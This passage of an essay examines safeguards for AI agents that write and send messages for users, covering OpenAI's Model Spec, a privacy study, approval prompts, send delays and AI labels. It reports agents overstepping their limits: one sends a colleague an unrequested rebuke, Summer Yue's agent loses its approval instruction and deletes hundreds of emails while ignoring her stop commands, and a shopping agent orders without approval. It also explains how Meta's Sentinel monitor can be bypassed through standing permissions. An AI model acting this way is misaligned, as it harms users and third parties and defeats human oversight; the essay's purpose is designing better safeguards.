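The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* included a rule that closely fits Ana's case. A model may advise a user who is having trouble with a peer, but it may "in no circumstances" message the peer on its own initiative. Under the document, a model should minimize side effects, including sending emails, and use methods that are easy to reverse and disrupt other people as little as possible. The user and agent should agree on what the agent may do and when it must stop and ask. The agent must then stay within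 those limits even if going further seems to be in the user's interest.

The October 2026 version keeps that last rule and includes an example about honesty towards third parties, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and customer service explains that only bereaved passengers are exempt. ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

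OpenAI has changed its rule on controlling side effects from a "root" rule, which no user could override, to a user-level one, which users can override explicitly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets this but passes on an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorise. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that the new version of the Model Spec has clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals.

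These rules still leave the agent a lot to judge. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects agents to fill in missing details themselves. Under the 2025 text, a model can take steps that a request logically requires without waiting for approval, but should ask before doing anything the request doesn't clearly imply. Ana's request to follow up on the project arguably covered emailing somebody, but the agent used the same two sentences to rebuke Ben, which the request did not cover.

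The honesty rule has a similar gap. The 2025 text forbids a model to mislead third parties unless the user explicitly overrides that default, but its definition of lying by omission mentions only information that would change the user's understanding. So it isn't clear whether an email signed "Ana" that Ana has never seen counts as misleading Ben. The accusation wouldn't have been a lie under any such rule, because the agent took it from the project plan.

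Anthropic guides Claude with a written constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. Relying on character leaves more to the model's judgement, which may suit the tone of an email because tone is hard to govern by rule. But OpenAI argues that its explicit defaults make a model's behaviour more predictable, and a user who lets an agent write to colleagues has good reason to want predictability.

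Of these safeguards, only training can improve a message as well as stop it. Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, for example, ChatGPT should help a user reconsider an angry email before sending it. The document describes an aim, however, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully follow the document.

### The right people and the right details

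Before a message goes out, a program could check its recipients against the user's request, which would mainly help with misdirected messages. A simple warning that a message is about to go to several people might have kept the three lawyers from being put in the same thread, and a rule against posting bank data to a workplace channel would have stopped the leak at Mac's company.

Names are a poor basis for such a check. Mint reports that when Shalini Dinesh used Muse to organise her son's birthday party, it treated two invited children with the same first name as one child and listed only one as coming. Dinesh noticed the mistake when she went over the list. An agent can confuse two contacts in an address book in the same way.

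Private details are harder to check for, because a message can be polite, accurate and correctly addressed and still reveal something it shouldn't. Clubic describes two examples from the new Model Spec. In the first, a user who has told ChatGPT about her pregnancy asks it to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant, and the message should mention only dietary restrictions. In the second, a user's friend, Leo, has recently stopped drinking, and ChatGPT should invite people to ramen and mini-golf for his birthday without explaining the choice.

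In both cases the agent has to use a private fact without repeating it. Meta advertises that Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out invitations. With the same memory, it could reveal each guest's restrictions to all the others.

People also seem to apply different standards when an agent shares private information. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, asked 169 people to judge messages that shared such information. Each participant took the part of the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about. For some participants, a human wrote the message, and for others the sender's AI agent did. Each participant saw ten of 60 scenarios, each with nine versions of the message that ranged from general to very detailed and from anonymous to fully identifiable. Participants marked each version as acceptable or not, which gave 1,650 personal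 boundaries.

People accepted fewer messages as the detail increased and as the person became easier to identify. When an agent did the sharing, recipients and senders sharing their own information became less tolerant of names and other identifiers. But when the information was about somebody else, recipients became more willing to accept detailed messages from an agent, as long as nobody could tell who that was.

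So Ana can't assume that her agent may share whatever she would share herself. If she tells a client that Ben is away for an operation, the client may take it as ordinary news between people who know each other, but the same sentence from her agent could seem like a leak.

Leaving out the name would help only a little in a team of four, where everyone can work out who is away. The study also can't show how much a leak damages trust, since Guo and colleagues measured what people found acceptable and chose scenarios that already broke ordinary privacy norms. Their results are most useful as a warning that the person with most at stake may be neither the user nor the recipient. Ben would have to tell Ana's agent what his boundaries are, but he has never dealt with it.

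Checking for a wrong recipient or private details would not have stopped the message to Ben, because it went to the person the agent intended and revealed nothing private.

### Asking the user

A user who reads a message before it goes out can catch rudeness, mistakes and wrong recipients. Ana would have stopped the message because she knew that the client was late and knew how she speaks to Ben. Approval helps less with messages that pass for the user's own words, because Ana still didn't write a condolence note that she approved in two seconds.

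A user can approve a message only if the agent asks her first, and an agent can lose the instruction to ask. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and the instruction was lost. The agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails, according to Yue's posts quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

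Yue's agent deleted emails, but an agent that can send them could lose the same instruction. Yue's agent later told her that it had saved "get explicit approval" as a hard rule in its memory file. An instruction in a file should survive compression better than one in a conversation, but nothing outside the agent enforces it.

In Meta's design for Muse, a second program called Sentinel checks the agent's actions. It runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but is separate at the system level, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without its approval. Axios explains that when Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Even if Muse loses track of the requirement to get the user's approval before sending an email, Sentinel should still request it.

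But according to the technology site SiliconANGLE, Sentinel notifies the user only if it can't find an existing policy that authorises the action. This is probably how Matt Robb's address got out, since he had given an "always allow" permission. A permission check also doesn't assess tone, so once a user has allowed emails to colleagues, a rude one will pass too.

Approval rules can also miss a type of action. Annica Benning had returned a swimsuit and asked Instinct to show her alternatives. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She never approved it, but Mint reported in October 2026 that a bikini was on its way and that she couldn't cancel the order. Instinct had paid with store credit, and the approval link applied only to credit cards. Similarly, a rule that covers email may not cover a text, a comment in a shared document or the note attached to a calendar invitation.

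Even when the request arrives, the user may not read it. The consumer site Techlicious reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, approved 93% of its requests, and that Anthropic associates this rate with "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because an attentive user would also have approved 93% of the requests if 93% were sensible. Meta executives raised a similar concern, telling Axios that people who must approve every small action may start doing it by reflex, and OpenAI's 2025 text contains a similar warning.

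How well a request for approval works depends on what it includes. Under the 2025 text, models should state what information they will send, who will receive it, and whether anything about the recipient or the request looks odd. Ana would learn almost nothing from "Send follow-up email?" If she saw Ben's name above the two sentences, she would be much more likely to stop, but she might still overlook what the message gives away. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with a positive attitude to AI failed to notice harmful leaks in an agent's drafts, or accepted them because the detail was useful.

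### When reading every message pays

Reading costs time, and saving time is the reason for having an agent. Suppose it takes Ana 10 seconds to check a message, and a bad message costs her 30 minutes of explaining and apologising. Checking pays if:

error rate × share of errors she catches × cost of a bad message > cost of a check

Thirty minutes is 1,800 seconds. If she catches every error, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 10 ÷ 1,800, or about 0.6%. If she is tired and catches only half, the threshold is 10 ÷ (0.5 × 1,800), or about 1.1%.

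Those are low thresholds. If Ana's agent were only as reliable as Benning thought her own agent was, 10 of Ana's next 100 messages would be bad. Reading all 100 would take her 17 minutes, and catching half of the bad ones would save her two and a half hours. That assumes each bad message would take up half an hour of her time, and many slips don't take up that much of anyone's time.

The calculation's biggest omission is any lasting loss of trust. Half an hour may cover the apology, but Ben could go on double-checking what Ana tells him, or take his ideas to somebody else, for months. If all of that costs her as much as five hours of work, the thresholds fall to a tenth of what they were:

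| Cost of a bad message | She catches every error | She catches half | She catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.6% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| 5 hours | 0.06% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Ana also doesn't bear the loss of Ben's time when he spends part of his day being angry or gathering evidence in his defence. An agent's user will therefore tend to check messages less than would be best for everyone.

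Other omissions make checking look quicker than it is. Ten seconds of reading may interrupt a task that takes two minutes to get back into. If each check takes two minutes and each bad message wastes 30, checking saves time only when the error rate is above about 6.7%. Ana can avoid most of these interruptions by reading her drafts in batches.

The calculation also assumes her attention is constant, but it probably drops as the requests pile up. Suppose her agent writes 100 messages a day. Ten are delicate, because they concern blame, money or people she hardly knows, and 5% of those go wrong. The other 90 are routine, and 0.1% of those go wrong, for a total of 0.59 bad messages a day. If she reads all 100 and catches half of the errors, she stops about 0.3 bad messages. If she reads only the ten delicate ones, which takes a tenth of the time, and is alert enough to catch 90% of their errors,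 she stops 0.45.

The percentages are invented, and the method works only if a filter can pick out the delicate messages. The filter should sort messages by what the agent has written rather than by what the user asked for, because a routine-sounding request such as "Follow up on the project" can produce a message that contains "you missed the deadline".

### A delay before sending

A system can hold a message for a while and let the user cancel it, instead of asking for approval. Unlike a message awaiting approval, a delayed message goes out if the user does nothing. A delay is therefore less of a nuisance than an approval request but also less safe, so it suits routine messages better than delicate ones.

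A delay could help with any of the four kinds of failure, if the user looks in time. It is particularly good against floods of messages. If Chris Boyd's agent had held its texts for ten minutes and shown him a list, he would have seen hundreds waiting and could have cancelled them all. A list of planned messages makes the delay useful, and Meta says that Muse shows its user everything it has done and plans to do.

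A delay before sending has to last until the user is free to check the message. Ten minutes would not have helped Ana, who was in a meeting. An hour might have been enough, if she had thought to look afterwards. But many messages can't wait an hour. Someone standing outside a house, for example, needs an answer at once.

Users also need to be able to cancel from wherever they are. Yue told her agent several times to stop deleting emails, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes. A cancel button should therefore be part of the system that sends the messages, so that it works even if the agent ignores a request in the chat.

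Delays work best for failures that someone would soon notice, but agents' failures often stay hidden. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 incidents involving AI agents since July 2025. Half went undiscovered for at least 70 days, and security controls detected only 11. Not all of these incidents involved messages, and a leak in a company's systems is harder to spot than a strange email in a sent folder. Still, an hour's delay protects only users who regularly check what their agent is about to send.

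### Saying that an agent wrote it

A message that gets through all of these steps can still carry a label saying it came from an AI agent. The label keeps recipients from mistaking the agent's words for the user's own. It can't correct a wrong price or recall a text sent to the wrong person. Recipients may hold a rude message less against the user if it is labeled, though the evidence for that is thin.

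The label should describe what happened accurately, because with a vague one the rebuke would still look like Ana's. The email could have begun with "Ana's AI agent wrote and sent this, and Ana has not read it," which is what Ben most needed to know. The line would have to be at the top, because otherwise he would read it only after the insult. If Ana would be embarrassed to send colleagues emails that begin like that, she should probably read them first.

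If Ana labels every message the agent sends, nobody can later catch her hiding the agent. Getting caught seems to damage trust more than disclosure does, and the chance of it grows with every unlabelled message. But disclosure also often lowers trust, and it makes warm words less convincing.

There is a further benefit that concerns the emails without a label. Suppose Ana's agent writes half of her emails. If it labels none of them, Ben has to give any kind message an even chance of being hers. If it labels 98% of its own, then out of every 100 emails, 50 are from Ana and only one is an unlabelled email from the agent. The chance that an unlabelled email is hers is:

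50 ÷ (50 + 1) ≈ 98%

If the agent labels only 80% of its emails, ten of them go out unlabelled, and the chance that Ana wrote any given unlabelled email falls to 50 ÷ 60, or 83%. Labels therefore protect the messages Ana writes herself only if the agent rarely omits one and Ben believes this. A single unlabelled message that turns out to be the agent's would undo much of that protection, so the mail system should add the label automatically rather than leave it to the agent.

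If an agent writes a note of thanks or condolence, labeling it as the agent's work takes away most of its warmth, and leaving the label off deceives the reader. The agent can still help without sending anything. It could tell Ana that Ben's mother has died, find the date of the funeral, keep an hour free in her calendar and leave the letter to her.
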